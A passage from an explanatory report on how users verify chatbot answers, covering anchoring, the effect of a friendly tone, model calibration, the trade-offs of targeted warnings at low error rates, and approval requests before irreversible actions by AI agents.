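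The chatbot's answers still influenced people who checked them. The odds of a correct final answer were about eight times higher when the chatbot was right than when it was wrong, and people who opened more ordinary web pages were not measurably more accurate.

The researchers attribute this to anchoring. Participants saw the chatbot's answer first, looked for agreement with it, and often accepted a single source that agreed. The experiment did not test this explanation. Another possibility is that even people who searched with an open mind could have found support for the chatbot's mistakes, because the researchers had used the most common misleading answers in search results as its wrong answers. For example, one question asked which non-primate animals were the first to show that they recognise themselves in a mirror. The correct answer was bottlenose dolphins, from a 2001 study, but many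 web pages credit Asian elephants, from a better-known 2006 study.

An experiment could distinguish between the two explanations by having half of the participants search before they see the chatbot's answer and the other half search afterwards. If anchoring is the cause, those who search first should be more accurate. If the web pages are the problem, the order should make little difference, and a warning to "check this answer" would need to include a reliable place to check it.

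A friendly version of the chatbot, which used emojis, roughly doubled the odds that people would agree with a wrong answer (p = .030). The researchers emphasise that this effect was significant only for wrong answers, but the estimate for right answers was almost as large (p = .057). A friendly tone therefore seems to make people more likely to agree with the chatbot whether it is right or wrong, and a warning in the same tone may have to overcome that tendency.

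Surveys suggest that people check more than their recorded behaviour shows. In *Verification Without Distrust*, Pyae (2026) surveyed 153 chatbot users, most of them students. About 67% said they double-checked chatbot information before acting on it, and the survey found no link between checking and trust in chatbots. But in the behaviour recorded for *The Decision to Verify*, people who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to open other web pages.

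Recorded behaviour deserves more weight than self-reports, because people seem to overstate how much they check. In the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues, participants said they based 64% to 72% of their answers partly on their own reading of the linked sources, but they clicked on links for only 31% to 35% of answers. Some may have counted reading a link's title as reading the source.

### When stated confidence doesn't match accuracy

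Highlighting and phrases of doubt both depend on an estimate of how likely an answer is to be wrong. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. If only 60% of them are right, users who trust the stated figure will expect 20 errors in 100 answers and get 40.

A useful warning has to be well calibrated, and its stated confidence also has to be lower for wrong answers than for right ones. A chatbot that is right 95% of the time and attaches "95% sure" to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but users learn no more about any one answer from that figure than from a standing warning.

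Research cited by Kim and colleagues found that language models were often overconfident, and that phrases such as "obviously" and "I'm not sure" in their answers were a poor guide to accuracy. When another team prompted GPT-3 to express certainty and doubt, its expressions of high certainty were especially unreliable. These measurements all predate the middle of 2024, so they can't establish how well calibrated the models of late 2026 are. A company that wants users to act on its model's stated confidence should publish how closely that confidence matches the model's accuracy in each subject, and repeat the comparison for each new version.

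The probability a model gives to a word is also an imperfect guide to whether a claim is true. A model may divide its probability between "large" and "big" when either would be correct, and it may give a high probability to a false date that appears on many web pages. Highlighting low-probability words would mark the adjective and miss the false date.

Asking the same question several times may give a better signal of whether an answer is wrong. *The Decision to Verify* obtained both right and wrong answers to its questions by repeatedly sampling GPT-4.1. A chatbot could do this before replying and warn the user when its answers disagree, but it would miss mistakes that the model makes every time.

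Some evidence suggests that users respond to better information about a model's confidence. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study in which researchers made a model's explanations reflect its internal confidence, and users' confidence in the answers then came closer to the model's accuracy.

### When errors become rare

As a chatbot improves, a larger share of its targeted warnings will be false alarms unless the warnings improve too. Take the invented warning from the discussion of standing warnings, which appears on 60% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. As before, a check takes two minutes and always reveals an error, and acting on a wrong answer wastes half an hour. For 10,000 answers, the results are:

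| Answers that are wrong | Wrong answers with a warning | Right answers with a warning | Share of warnings that are correct | Time saved by checking every answer with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,200 | 400 | 75% | 547 hours |
| 5% | 300 | 475 | 39% | 124 hours |
| 1% | 60 | 495 | 11% | 12 hours |
| 0.1% | 6 | 500 | 1% | −14 hours |

With these numbers, the warnings help users decide what to check only when the error rate is between about 0.6% and 14.5%. At 0.1%, users would lose time by following the warnings, so they would have good reason to ignore them. At 20%, the warnings would save a lot of time, but almost one in ten answers without a warning would also be wrong, so users would do better to check every answer.

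If only 1% of answers are wrong, the developer would have to cut false alarms from 5% of right answers to about 1% to keep 39% of warnings correct. That may become harder as models improve, because if developers first remove the errors that are easy to detect, the model will have given a larger share of the remaining errors with high confidence.

Higher stakes make warnings worthwhile at much lower error rates. If a wrong answer wastes 50 hours instead of half an hour, the same warning is useful for error rates between about 0.006% and 0.16%. Above that range, people are better off checking every answer. If a chatbot rarely makes mistakes, a targeted warning therefore makes more sense on an answer about a drug dose than on a film recommendation.

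Most of the experiments provide little evidence about warnings on AI that is rarely wrong. The AI was wrong about half the time in both of Kim and colleagues' experiments, in Bo and colleagues' and in *The Decision to Verify*. A warning that improves decisions at that error rate could make them worse when 99 answers in 100 are right.

### When an agent acts without showing each step

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as finding a flight, filling in the forms and paying. If the user sees only the result, they miss any expression of doubt about an earlier step. Errors that are rare in each step can still be common across the whole task. If each step is right 99% of the time, errors are independent and the agent never corrects them, the chance of completing 50 steps without an error is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%.

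A warning with an AI agent's final result may also come too late, because the agent may already have acted, for example by buying a ticket. A warning would be more useful before an action that can't be undone. Developers can identify such actions without knowing how likely an error is. They can list payments, deletions and messages to other people in advance, and have the agent wait for approval.

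In Pyae's survey, 67% of respondents preferred to confirm or approve a chatbot's actions before it did anything automatically. The survey did not test whether people read approval requests carefully, and Vance and colleagues' app-store experiment suggests that they may not if the requests are frequent. Users will probably give each request less attention if an agent asks them to approve all 50 steps of a task than if it asks only before paying.

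The request also has to show what the payment depends on. A user who sees only "Pay C$800 for this flight?" can't tell that the agent misread the refund rules twenty steps earlier. A request that includes the refund rule and a link to the airline's page would let the user check the rule before paying.
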